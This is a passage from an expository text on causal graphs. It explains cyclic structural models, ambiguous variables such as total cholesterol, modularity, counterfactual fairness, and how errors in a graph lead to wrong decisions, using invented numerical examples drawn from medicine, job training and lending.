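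Monthly averages bring the loop back, because price and demand change each other within a month. Averaging over several steps, or skipping some of them, also mixes their noise. *Beware of Instantaneous Dependence in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the mixed noise terms are no longer independent of each other, which an algorithm could mistake for a hidden confounder. This is probably common in business data. According to *seq2cause* (2026), which introduces a discovery method for event logs, events often look simultaneous only because of rounded times, coarse logging or batching.

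Some methods can partly correct for skipped or averaged time steps. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) tested one on simulated series that kept only every second, third, fourth or fifth step. It had higher precision and F1 than methods that ignore the gaps, and did only slightly worse when the gaps were long. For averaged data, *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) argues that methods designed for simultaneous effects can sometimes reveal delayed ones. But a shop that can log its prices weekly would do better to log them than to rely on either kind of correction.

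### Keeping the loop

If only the long-run outcome matters, an SCM can keep the cycle. Without the subscripts, the market becomes P = 5 + 0.25·D and D = 100 − 2·P. The only solution is a price of £20 and a demand of 60. An intervention still replaces the equation for the variable it sets. Setting the price to £24 gives a demand of 52, and setting demand to 80 (perhaps through government purchases) gives a price of £25.

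Other loops have no such solution. Bongers and colleagues give the example of x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, which any two equal numbers satisfy. If the first equation becomes x₁ = x₂ + 1, no numbers satisfy both equations. Similarly, two shops that match each other's prices could settle at any price, but if one always charges £1 more than the other, and the other keeps matching it, prices will rise forever. These shops have the same graph as the market, an arrow each way between two variables, so the graph alone doesn't show whether the model makes a prediction.

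An intervention can also leave a solvable model with no solution. Suppose shop A matches shop B's price, and B charges A's price plus £1 for every unit of sales above 10, or minus £1 for every unit below. Sales are 30 minus A's price in pounds. The only solution is a price of £20 and sales of 10. If a regulator fixes sales at 12, B has to charge £2 more than A while A still matches B, and no pair of prices satisfies both rules.

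Bongers and colleagues show that in cyclic SCMs, d-separation may also give the wrong independences, and the arrows may not match the effects of interventions. To avoid these problems, they define a class of "simple" SCMs, in which the equations for any subset of the variables have exactly one solution given the rest. The market is a simple SCM. These models keep the convenient properties of acyclic ones, with a more general rule in place of d-separation, and many discovery algorithms work on them with little or no change. An analyst can therefore still use SCMs when there is a feedback loop, but needs to know enough about the equations to check that they have a unique solution.

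### An enzyme that remembers its starting point

Some systems have equilibria that no SCM can represent. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves this for a basic chemical reaction. An enzyme (E) binds to a substrate (S) to form a complex (C), which releases a product and frees the enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out.

The natural way to build an SCM of the equilibrium is to set each variable's rate of change to zero, which gives one equation per variable. But the enzyme is always either free (E) or bound (C), so E falls by as much as C rises, and their two equations are equivalent. That leaves three distinct equations for four unknowns, which many sets of values satisfy. The equilibrium the system reaches also depends on the total enzyme at the start. With the reaction rates in Blom and colleagues' simulations, the substrate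 level settles at 0.80 if the starting total is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2.

Adding the starting total to one of the equations doesn't work. If an experimenter holds any three of the variables fixed at compatible values, the fourth settles where its rate of change is zero, and that value doesn't depend on the starting total. An SCM that predicts these experiments correctly must therefore use the original four equations, which don't determine the system's equilibrium when no variable is held fixed.

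Blom and colleagues instead propose causal constraints models, which list equations along with the interventions under which each one holds. For the enzyme, "free plus bound equals the starting total" holds unless somebody fixes E or C. In a market, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price. The law relating the pressure and temperature of a gas in a sealed container holds under every intervention, whereas an SCM would let a user set the two to a combination of values that no gas could have. Causal constraints models can also represent systems that never reach equilibrium. In a standard model of deer and wolves, the two populations usually rise and fall forever, but an SCM built from the equilibrium equations predicts steady numbers.

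The extra labels are necessary because unlabelled equilibrium equations don't show which equation an intervention replaces, as *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) notes in its review of this work. But causal constraints models, as Blom and colleagues introduced them, have no intuitive graph, so an analyst can't use a graph to find an adjustment set.

Blom and colleagues show that if nobody can act directly on the complex, an SCM of the other three variables still captures the equilibrium completely. So whether this reaction has an adequate SCM depends partly on what the decision-maker can do to it.

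### Total cholesterol

A graph can also fail because one of its variables combines things with different effects. The standard example treats total cholesterol as the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. (This simplifies the medicine, and it is now disputed whether raising HDL protects the heart.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of heart disease rises by 0.02 for each unit of LDL and falls by 0.03 for each unit of HDL. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL raises total cholesterol by 10 and the risk by 0.2. A diet that adds 10 units of HDL raises the total by the same amount but lowers the risk by 0.3. A diet that adds 6 units of LDL and 4 of HDL also raises the total by 10 but leaves the risk unchanged. Raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no single effect on the risk, even if we know exactly how LDL and HDL affect it.

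Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an action ambiguous. In their example, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if only one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is 0.8 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is. Given how common each combination is in their hypothetical population, about 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease. Neither way of giving someone medium cholesterol produces a 61% chance of heart disease, and more data would only make the 61% estimate more precise.

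A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly measure the effect of whichever diet it used, and researchers could easily mistake this for the effect of total cholesterol. Something like this seems to have happened in early experiments that used diets to change people's total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) reports that some of these experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found the opposite.

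A total can also be unambiguous. In another example from Spirtes and Scheines, a medium total gives a 0.3 risk of heart disease whether LDL or HDL is high. Heart disease is then independent of LDL and HDL given the total, and an analyst who has measured all these variables can check this. Ordinary faithfulness rules this case out because the independence comes from two risks being equal, not from the graph, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption.

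Allowing for ambiguity makes discovery algorithms much less informative. In the first example, Spirtes and Scheines list 12 questions about whether one measured variable affects another. With unlimited data, an algorithm can answer six of them if it assumes that no action is ambiguous, but only two if it doesn't. For the rest it has to return "can't tell".

A model can replace total cholesterol with its parts, but the parts may be hard to measure. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that laboratories usually calculate LDL from the total and other measurements, so a model may need to include all of these quantities. The paper links the total to its parts with a constraint instead of a causal equation, so that no intervention can set them to values that don't add up.

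### When a coarse variable is good enough

Almost every variable in medicine or economics combines finer ones. "Training" covers many courses, and "open surgery" covers operations by many surgeons. Research on causal abstraction studies when a coarse model can safely replace a detailed one. The main requirement is that acting on the detailed system and then summarising the result should give the same answer as acting on the coarse model directly. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls this interventional consistency.

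Total cholesterol fails this test. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) attributes the failure to grouping "high LDL, low HDL" with "low LDL, high HDL" when their effects differ. Few coarse variables will pass exactly, so it helps to measure how badly one fails, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes how to turn the consistency requirement into a measure of error. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk of heart disease differs by 0.7 between the two ways of reaching a medium total, which is far too much to ignore.

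Reversing an arrow may not make a causal graph valid. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers an example with only two variables, total cholesterol and heart disease, and argues that neither direction gives a valid model of the interventions it considers. It also warns that a discovery method can identify a unique graph that still predicts the effects of interventions incorrectly.

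Another approach is to define what an intervention on the coarse variable means. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) defines it as drawing the detailed values at random from the cases that already have the chosen coarse value. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, setting total cholesterol to medium then gives a single risk of 61%. That figure is correct only for a policy that reproduces the existing mix of LDL and HDL, which a real diet probably wouldn't do.

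*From Local to Cluster* (2026) instead treats a group of variables as a cluster and defines an intervention on the cluster as setting every variable in it. The decision-maker must then choose values for both LDL and HDL, which removes the ambiguity. The coarse graphs can contain cycles even if the detailed graph has none. For example, if one part of a person's health affects their income, and their income from investments affects another part of their health, then a graph with only "health" and "income" needs arrows in both directions.

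### A bolted toaster

Even if every variable is precise, do(X = x) assumes that somebody could replace the equation for X and leave the others alone. Philosophers call this property modularity. Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many causal systems don't have it, and gives the example of a toaster. When the toast is ready, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it has to move exactly as the lever does. We can delete the equation for the rack from an SCM, but to do the same to the toaster somebody would have to unbolt the rack, and the result would be a different machine.

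Cartwright mainly argues against the claim that every effect has some cause of its own that can vary it separately. The do operator needs only the weaker assumption that a system with one equation replaced is possible. Cartwright says she sees no grounds for assuming this in general either, but she doesn't argue the point at length.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that each effect depends on background conditions that other effects don't share. The bolt might be such a condition for the rack. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the machine this toaster, not one of the causes at work inside it. She adds that outside disturbances often destroy a mechanism instead of adjusting it. Pearl argues that "what if" questions would be ambiguous without modularity, but Cartwright replies that any rule that always gives a yes or no answer would remove the ambiguity.

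Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the closely related Markov condition, which connects a graph to independences among its variables. They argued that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate effects is implicitly committed to the condition. After Cartwright's criticisms, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their argument and rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still considered the proof invalid.

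A decision-maker can act without resolving this dispute, because only the actions under consideration have to be possible. Cartwright's discussion of placebos illustrates this. Giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for, so a doctor can't change only the amount of drug in the body. Researchers deal with this by giving the control group a dummy pill and comparing the results, rather than by looking for a way to give the drug without that effect. Suppose 60% of patients recover with the drug, 50% with the dummy and 42% with nothing. If the effects add up, the drug itself is responsible for 10 percentage points, but a doctor choosing between this prescription and no treatment should expect a gain of 18 points.

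*Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the total effect of a drug and the contribution of its target, using the CAST trial. The drugs in that trial suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, but patients who took them died at a higher rate. Doctors could suppress the irregular heartbeats only by giving a drug that also did other things.

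### Arrows that only record independences

A DAG can also be correct without describing causes. Statisticians use DAGs to summarise which variables are independent of which, and an arrow X → Y in such a DAG doesn't mean X causes Y. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Dawid argues that drawing causal conclusions from independences in observational data needs more explicit justification than it usually gets. He wants researchers to keep the formal language of causation separate from their intuitive assumptions about what causes what.

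His later survey of what a DAG can mean, *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), favours graphs with extra nodes that represent interventions. In the job-training example, X → Y and Y → X imply the same independences, but they differ once we add a node F for whether people choose training themselves or the government assigns it. If training leads to jobs and nothing confounds the two, the graph is F → X → Y, and employment is independent of F among people with the same training status. If job prospects lead to training, the graph is F → X ← Y, and employment is independent of F overall. With F in the graph, the arrow's direction has a definite meaning that researchers can test by assigning some people to training.

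### Race and sex as variables

Modularity matters in practice when people ask whether a decision would have been different if the applicant had been of another race or sex. Kusner and colleagues turned this question into a formal criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A lender's prediction about an applicant is counterfactually fair if its probabilities would have been the same had that applicant belonged to another group. An analyst checks this with the method used to ask whether a treatment caused a particular death, but changes the applicant's race and recalculates variables such as schooling and income. Kusner and colleagues prefer this to comparing average predictions under do(race), because unfair treatment of individuals in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

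The calculation needs race to be a node with an equation of its own. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to treating social categories this way. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises their view, social practices, beliefs and relations make up a category such as sex. If so, some of the arrows out of "sex" mistakenly connect a whole to its own parts, as an arrow from total cholesterol to LDL would. The category also couldn't change while those practices stayed the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a related objection from Kohler-Hausmann, that these counterfactuals reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a category and using them to debate which practices are discriminatory.

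Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that if race is a social construct, it may be impossible to vary it separately from the social conditions that give it meaning. They suggest that counterfactual fairness may require race to be a biological attribute, and most social scientists reject that view of race.

Some people who accept the causal framework also have doubts. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) questions whether any real dataset fits the graphs that causal fairness methods use. These graphs usually give race no causes and assume independent noise, which treats race as if it were assigned at random. But parents' race affects both a child's race and the child's upbringing. Adding parents' race to the graph raises the same problem for the parents.

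One reply is to choose a narrower action. Kusner and colleagues point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which they interpret as interventions on perceived race. An employer can do this, and the effect on interview offers is well defined. The experiment shows whether recruiters treat the same application differently when the name changes, but not how discrimination in schools or housing affected what the applicant could include.

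*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the intervention by using backtracking counterfactuals. In these, every equation stays in place, and different background conditions account for the person belonging to another group. The method doesn't assume modularity and allows for socially constructed categories. But many different backgrounds could lead to the same category, so the analyst has to decide which are relevant. The criticism seems strongest against treating race as one variable with one effect, and much weaker against studying the effect of the name on an application.

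### Unknown graphs and ill-defined ones

If a hospital doesn't know whether Z influenced treatment or resulted from it, the graph is unknown, and the hospital can find out by asking a surgeon, checking the dates in the records or running an experiment. The graph is ill-defined if the hospital wants to know the effect of raising total cholesterol, because that effect depends on how much of the rise is LDL and how much is HDL. More evidence about the total won't help, so the hospital has to measure LDL and HDL separately or ask about a particular diet.

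The two problems can look alike, since trials may conflict because an action is ambiguous or because they enrolled different kinds of patients. A useful check is whether two people could both follow the instruction correctly and get different results from the same patients. "Raise total cholesterol" fails this check, while "prescribe this drug at this dose for a year" comes much closer. A precise action can still have an unknown graph, since doctors may have prescribed the drug mainly to sicker patients.

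An action only needs to be defined precisely enough for the decision. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* recommends asking whether the unresolved pathways could change the choice, and recording in prose what the graph leaves out, such as the clinical meaning of the variables and the timing of effects. With the invented cholesterol figures, a diet that raises total cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease if LDL makes up more than 60% of the rise. If every diet on offer exceeds that share, the hospital can reject them all without knowing the exact LDL share for each.

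## How does an error in the graph reach the decision?

A wrong graph causes harm only when somebody acts on it. To decide whether to act, the analyst reads an adjustment set off the graph, uses it to estimate an effect, and compares the estimate with a threshold, such as the cost of the action. An error in the graph can stop mattering at any of these steps. The wrong graph and the correct one may share an adjustment set, different adjustment sets may give similar estimates, and very different estimates may fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, the error changes the action, and sometimes also the data that later decisions rely on.

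### A missing arrow that changes the sign

Take the job-training example again, with X as weeks of training, Z as motivation and Y as earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

Z = noise,  X = Z + noise,  Y = −0.2·X + Z + noise

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Each week of training lowers earnings by 0.2, perhaps because it takes time away from work. Motivated people train more and also earn more.

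An analyst draws Z → X → Y and leaves out the arrow from motivation to earnings. Nothing confounds training and earnings in this graph, so the analyst regresses Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. X has variance 2 and covariance 1 with Z, so its covariance with Y is −0.2 × 2 + 1 = 0.6, and the slope is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Controlling for Z would have given the correct effect, −0.2. An agency that trusted the estimate of 0.3 would expand a programme that lowers earnings.

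The wrong graph allows the analyst to control for motivation (Z), the only direct cause of training (X). But if motivation affected only training, as this graph assumes, controlling for it would remove half the variance in X and double the variance of the estimate, with no benefit. A careful analyst would therefore leave Z out.

A test on the data could have exposed this mistake. The wrong graph implies that earnings are independent of motivation among people with the same amount of training, but their correlation is 0.58. About 22 observations would give an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. But researchers would have to measure motivation and run the test, which they rarely report doing.

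### A drug that looks safe in hospital

An analyst can also control for a collider without meaning to. In another invented example, 10,000 people take a drug and 10,000 similar people don't. The drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 2% to 3%, so 300 users and 200 non-users have one. Everyone who has a heart attack goes to hospital. The drug also causes dizziness, which sends 10% of the remaining users to hospital, while 1% of the remaining non-users go there for other reasons.

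The hospital therefore sees 1,270 users and 298 non-users. Of these, 24% of the users and 67% of the non-users have had a heart attack. A hospital that studies only its own patients would conclude that the drug protects the heart. If its doctors then prescribed the drug to another 10,000 people, they would cause about 100 extra heart attacks.

Admission is a collider here, as survival was in the marital-status surveys, and using only hospital patients controls for it. A graph that contains only the drug and heart attacks does not show this.

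### Missing, reversed and extra arrows

Reversing an arrow can do as much harm as leaving one out. If the analyst in the training example includes all three arrows but draws X → Z instead of Z → X, motivation becomes a mediator in the graph. The analyst then leaves it out of the regression and gets +0.3 again. No independence test can distinguish the two graphs, because they are Markov equivalent.

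An extra arrow that fits the causal order usually only makes the estimate noisier. If motivation had no effect on earnings, an analyst who controlled for it would still estimate −0.2 on average, but would need twice as many people for the same precision.

Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, used simulations to compare the three kinds of error. Their algorithm looks for the interventions that will bring several variables to target averages. It runs experiments one after another and updates its estimate of each arrow's strength, but takes the graph as given.

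For example, suppose each unit of X₁ adds 0.8 to X₂, and the aim is to raise the average of each by 1. The right action is to push X₁ up by 1 and X₂ by 0.2, since the change in X₁ adds the other 0.8 to X₂. If the graph lacks the arrow from X₁ to X₂, the algorithm pushes X₂ up by 1 as well, and the average of X₂ rises by 1.8. More experiments don't help, because the algorithm never estimates the strength of an arrow that isn't in its graph.

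On random five-variable graphs, all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse as more arrows were missing or reversed. Extra arrows make learning slower, but they did relatively little harm because the data can show that an arrow's strength is zero. In a test on 36 genes in melanoma cells, a version of the algorithm that joined every pair of genes generally did worse than one that used a sparser graph learned from data, though it still beat choosing experiments at random.

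Tests of causal bandits also suggest that a few extra arrows are tolerable. A causal bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks an action, observes the reward, and uses a causal graph to learn the best action faster. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always taking the best action. In *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) gave their algorithm a graph with two false extra arrows. Over 5,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than with the true graph.

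Varıcı and colleagues' mathematical guarantee weakens more. It limits regret to an amount that grows with d^(L + ½), where d is the largest number of direct causes of any variable and L is the length of the longest path. With L = 2, an extra arrow that raises d from 3 to 4 roughly doubles the limit. They did not test missing or reversed arrows.

Missing arrows are sometimes harmless too. In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) designed an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send someone a phone notification encouraging exercise. The algorithm tracked variables selected using an expert's graph and learned from experience when a notification was worth sending. They then simulated users for whom the graph lacked real arrows, such as a direct effect of notifications on people's commitment to being active. The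 algorithm still outperformed the alternatives, because it was tracking the right variables in these cases even though the graph was wrong.

A reversed arrow may affect even advice that doesn't seem causal. Software developers often hear that dropping features from a model's training data tends to make the model less fair. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on US census data with two Markov equivalent graphs, one with an arrow from gender to occupation and one with that arrow reversed. They generated a dataset from each graph and trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners. Dropping features tended to widen the gap when the arrow ran from gender to occupation, in one case by 0.15, but narrowed it every time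 when the arrow was reversed.

Equivalent graphs can generate identical data, so the arrow's direction alone may not explain why the two datasets differed. They probably differed because Monjezi and colleagues fitted linear equations, which may suit one direction better than the other. A developer's conclusion about which features to keep would still have depended on which dataset they relied on.

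### Extra arrows in fault diagnosis

When a computer system fails, automated fault diagnosis tries to identify the broken components by comparing records from before and after the failure. A component is a root cause if its own equation has changed. If the diagnosis is wrong, engineers may repair a working component and leave a broken one in place.

Suppose a website's switch turns on a backup server exactly when traffic is heavy, which is half the time, and heavy traffic makes pages load slowly. Pages are then always slow when the backup is on. After a fault, the switch turns the backup on and off at random, so pages are slow only half the time the backup is on. The association between the backup and slow pages has changed, although pages respond to traffic just as before. Engineers whose graph leaves out traffic would wrongly conclude that something besides the switch had broken, while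 engineers who include traffic as a hidden confounder can attribute the change to the switch alone.

But a graph that includes a nonexistent hidden confounder can lead to the opposite mistake, because engineers can attribute the effects of a real second fault to the confounder. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three components, W, X and Z, in which W and X have broken. The table lists the sets of components whose equations could have changed to produce the data.

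| Graph | Possible sets of root causes | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Some arrows missing | {W, X, Z} | {W, X, Z} |
| True graph | {W, X} or {W, X, Z} | {W, X} |
| Extra arrows | {W} or {W, X} or {W, X, Z} | {W} |

If engineers repair the smallest set, missing arrows lead them to replace Z even though it works, and extra arrows lead them to leave X broken. Rahman and colleagues prove that adding arrows never removes a set from the list, so the correct set is still on it when the graph has extra arrows. But the engineers can't identify that set by collecting more of the same data, because every set on the list fits the data perfectly.

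An extra arrow that represents a hidden confounder is worse than the extra arrows in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. With enough data, those arrows would turn out to have no strength, but data often cannot rule out a hidden confounder. The extra arrow can therefore leave only bounds on the effect of an action, and these may include both positive and negative values.

The problem was small in Rahman and colleagues' own simulations. With the true graph, their method found exactly the right set in 88% of cases in one run and 84% in another. The rate was 84% after they added false arrows, including false hidden confounders, that increased the total number of arrows by half, and 76% after they deleted half the arrows.

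### Using the same data twice

Analysts often estimate the effect from the same data that an algorithm used to choose the graph. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of samples, but the usual formula assumes that the graph was fixed before anyone saw the data.

In a variant of the training example, motivation raises earnings by 0.2 per unit instead of 1, and the analyst has data on 100 people. The analyst tests whether motivation affects earnings when training is held fixed. If the result is not significant at the 5% level, the analyst deletes the arrow from motivation to earnings and regresses earnings on training alone.

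The test misses the arrow about 71% of the time. In those samples, the estimate centres on −0.1 instead of the true −0.2, and it looks more precise than it should because the interval is about ±0.14 instead of ±0.20. The interval therefore contains the true effect only about 71% of the time. In the remaining samples, the analyst rightly controls for motivation, but these are mostly samples in which chance exaggerated motivation's effect, so the interval contains the true effect about 92% of the time. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true effect about 77% of the time. It would do so 95% of the time if the analyst always controlled for motivation.

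*Valid Inference after Causal Discovery* (Gradu and colleagues, 2022) found that running a discovery algorithm and then estimating effects from the same data produced intervals that missed the true effect far too often. One remedy is to choose the graph with half the data and estimate the effect with the other half. This keeps a chance pattern in the data from influencing both steps, but it doesn't help if the chosen graph is wrong. *Post-selection Inference for Causal Effects after Causal Discovery* (Chang, Guo and Malinsky, 2024) proposes repeating the discovery step many times with random changes to the test results, estimating the effect under each resulting graph, and combining the intervals. The combined interval is wider, but it can contain the true effect even if most of the graphs are wrong.

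### Counting wrong effects

Peng and colleagues used the structural intervention distance, which Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann introduced. It is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which controlling for the first variable's direct causes in the estimated graph would give the wrong effect on the second.

If the stone-size graph is true and an algorithm returns the blood-pressure graph, a single wrong arrow makes four of the six effects wrong. These are the effects of treatment on cure and on Z, and of Z on treatment and on cure. The graph is right only about the effects of cure on treatment and on Z, which are both zero. By contrast, the ten-variable chain with 36 false arrows has a structural intervention distance of zero, because it has the right causal order.

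The score can still miss an error that matters. When the analyst in the first training example left out the arrow from motivation to earnings, the graph still showed motivation as a direct cause of training. The structural intervention distance assumes that the analyst controls for motivation, so it counts the effect of training on earnings as correct. But the analyst had good reason not to control for motivation, and got +0.3. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024), by Henckel and colleagues, extends the score to other ways of choosing an adjustment set. If the rule is to pick the set expected to give the most precise estimate, the set is empty here and the extended score counts the effect as wrong.

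Both scores weight every pair of variables equally, but a hospital choosing between A and B needs only one of the six effects to be right.

### Wrong estimates and right decisions

Suppose an agency will fund a training programme if each week of training raises earnings by more than its cost of 0.1. In the first training example, leaving out motivation adds 0.5 to the estimated effect. If the true effect were 0.2, the agency would estimate 0.7, more than three times the true effect, but would still be right to fund the programme. In the second example, leaving out motivation adds only 0.1. If the true effect were 0.05, the agency would estimate 0.15 and wrongly fund the programme.

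That second mistake loses only 0.05 per week, however, because that is how far the programme's effect falls short of its cost. When there are two options, the loss from a wrong estimate can never exceed the size of its error. The error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, and the loss is then the distance from the threshold to the true effect. A large error may therefore cause a large loss or none.

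Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2022) that confounded data can sometimes lead to better decisions than unconfounded data. Suppose the true effect of training is +0.2 and a small randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate would exceed the cost of 0.1 only about 63% of the time. A large confounded dataset that always gives +0.7 would lead to the right decision every time. But with the same bias, the estimate would be +0.3 if the true effect were −0.2, and would wrongly favour training. The agency can therefore rely on the confounded data only if it has some reason to think that the bias favours the right decision.

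For the kidney-stone figures, the table shows the regret from using a wrong graph, in cures lost per 100 patients.

| | Z is like stone size | Z is like blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A for everyone | 0 | 4.6 |
| Choose B for everyone | 5.4 | 0 |

If the hospital wrongly treats Z as stone size, its estimate of A's advantage over B is wrong by 10 points, but it loses only 4.6 cures per 100 patients.

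The hospital might also count the complications of open surgery. If it considered them as bad as losing six cures per 100 patients, B would be better in both columns, and the hospital would not need to know which graph was right. If it considered them less bad than losing 5.4 cures per 100, the choice would still depend on the graph, and the hospital would have to decide how likely each graph is or how cautious to be.

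### When decisions produce the data

So far the data came before the decision. But people often learn from the results of their own earlier choices, and choices based on a wrong graph can keep producing data that seem to support it.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an example by the economist Ran Spiegler. A disease causes a harmless symptom, and a supplement hides the symptom without affecting the disease. The true graph is supplement → symptom ← disease, but one person believes it is supplement → symptom → disease.

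Suppose this person has the disease in half of all months, and that the disease always causes the symptom unless she takes the supplement, which she does at random in half of all months. The disease is then present in every month with the symptom and in a third of the months without it. Using her graph, she calculates that her risk of disease is one in three with the supplement and two in three without it, but her true risk is one in two either way.

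If lowering her risk by a third is just worth the price of the supplement to her, she has no reason to change her habits. If she took it less often, the symptom would seem more closely linked to the disease and she would want to take it more; the reverse would happen if she took it more often. So she keeps taking it half the time and paying for a supplement that doesn't help her. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning that her choices produce the data that justify them.

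She could find the mistake by comparing how often she is ill with and without the supplement. Spiegler's model assumes that she never makes this comparison, because her graph has no direct arrow from the supplement to the disease. Real people may be more willing to check, and Ambuehl and colleagues note that most applications of such models are still theoretical.

Medical researchers risk a similar error when they use a marker such as blood pressure in place of an outcome that takes decades to observe. Suppose salt intake has a correlation of 0.71 with blood pressure, and blood pressure has a correlation of −0.71 with length of life. A researcher who assumes the chain salt → blood pressure → length of life multiplies the two and infers a correlation of −0.5 between salt and length of life, but the true correlation could be zero. Ambuehl and colleagues report a proof that 0.5 is the largest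 false correlation that one marker can produce in a model with Gaussian variables. With a long enough chain of markers, the false correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1.

### Right about the data, wrong about the action

A wrong graph can predict perfectly and still lead to the wrong action. Any graph that is Markov equivalent to the true graph is good enough for predicting one variable from others. The two-variable graphs for job training, for example, differed only in what they implied would happen if everyone enrolled.

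Spiegler worked out when a person with a wrong graph will still judge an action correctly, whatever the strengths of the true effects. If the person observes nothing before acting, their graph, or one equivalent to it, must have an arrow between every pair of variables among the action and the outcomes they care about. No other variable in that graph may cause any of these.

The supplement graph fails this test because no arrow joins the supplement and the disease. Adding one would correct the decision, even if the arrow between the symptom and the disease were still reversed. The person would then compare her months with and without the supplement and find no difference.

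Sometimes the decision itself protects people from a wrong graph. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, considers firms and workers who forecast inflation after seeing how fast the money supply is growing. In his model, money growth causes inflation, and inflation affects employment. The forecasters wrongly believe that employment is an independent cause of inflation. Measured from their averages, the variables follow these equations:

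inflation = money growth + noise
employment = inflation − λ·forecast + noise

Here λ is the extent to which expecting inflation cancels its effect on employment. The correct forecast equals money growth, but the forecasters predict

forecast = money growth / (1 + τ(1 − λ))

where τ is the variance of the noise in inflation divided by the variance of the noise in employment.

Suppose the two variances are equal, so τ = 1, and money growth is 4 points above average. If forecasts don't affect employment (λ = 0), the forecasters predict that inflation will be only 2 points above average. If expected inflation has no effect on employment (λ = 1), they correctly predict 4, even though their graph is wrong.

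This is because the forecasters treat employment as unrelated to money growth. When λ = 0, that is false, because money growth raises inflation, which raises employment. When λ = 1, their own forecast cancels that effect, so employment depends only on the noise and is unrelated to money growth. An outside economist who made the same causal mistake, but whose forecasts influenced nobody, would not be protected from it. Nor would the forecasters if λ were 0.5, in which case they would predict about 2.7.

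### Advice to rejected applicants

Algorithmic recourse is advice to people rejected by an automated system on what to change to be accepted. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose income and savings together reach a set threshold, and an applicant is £3,000 short. In the bank's records, people with £1,000 more income have £500 more in savings on average.

If higher income leads people to save more, the applicant needs to raise her income by only £2,000, because her savings will rise by £1,000. But family wealth might explain why people with high incomes have more savings. In that case, her savings would stay the same, and she would still be £1,000 short after following the advice. If the bank makes the opposite mistake, it will tell her to raise her income by £3,000 when £2,000 would have been enough. The higher target works under both graphs, but it may take her much longer to reach.

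Even with a correct graph, the advice could fail, because it concerns one person and her savings may not respond like the average person's. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020) that nobody can guarantee successful advice without knowing the true equations. They propose choosing the action that takes the least effort among those with a high probability of success.

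Recourse can also change the bank's data. If many applicants raise their incomes without saving more, the link between income and savings in later records will weaken. A bank that keeps the wrong graph but updates its estimates will then tell new applicants to aim for a larger raise. This advice is better, but by then earlier applicants will have followed the old advice and been rejected again.

The bank can lose money as well. Suppose its model also gives higher scores to applicants who close unused bank accounts, because people with few accounts have usually repaid their loans. If closing accounts doesn't make anyone better able to repay, applicants who follow advice to close them will get loans but will be no more likely to repay.

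## How should one decide when several graphs remain possible?

In the kidney-stone example, treatment A cures 5.4 more patients per 100 than treatment B if Z is like stone size, and 4.6 fewer if Z is like blood pressure. A hospital that cannot tell which graph is right still has to choose a treatment. It can work out the range of effects that the possible graphs allow, weight the graphs by their probability, or choose the treatment that would do the least harm if it proved wrong. These approaches need different information and sometimes lead to different choices.

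### One effect for each graph

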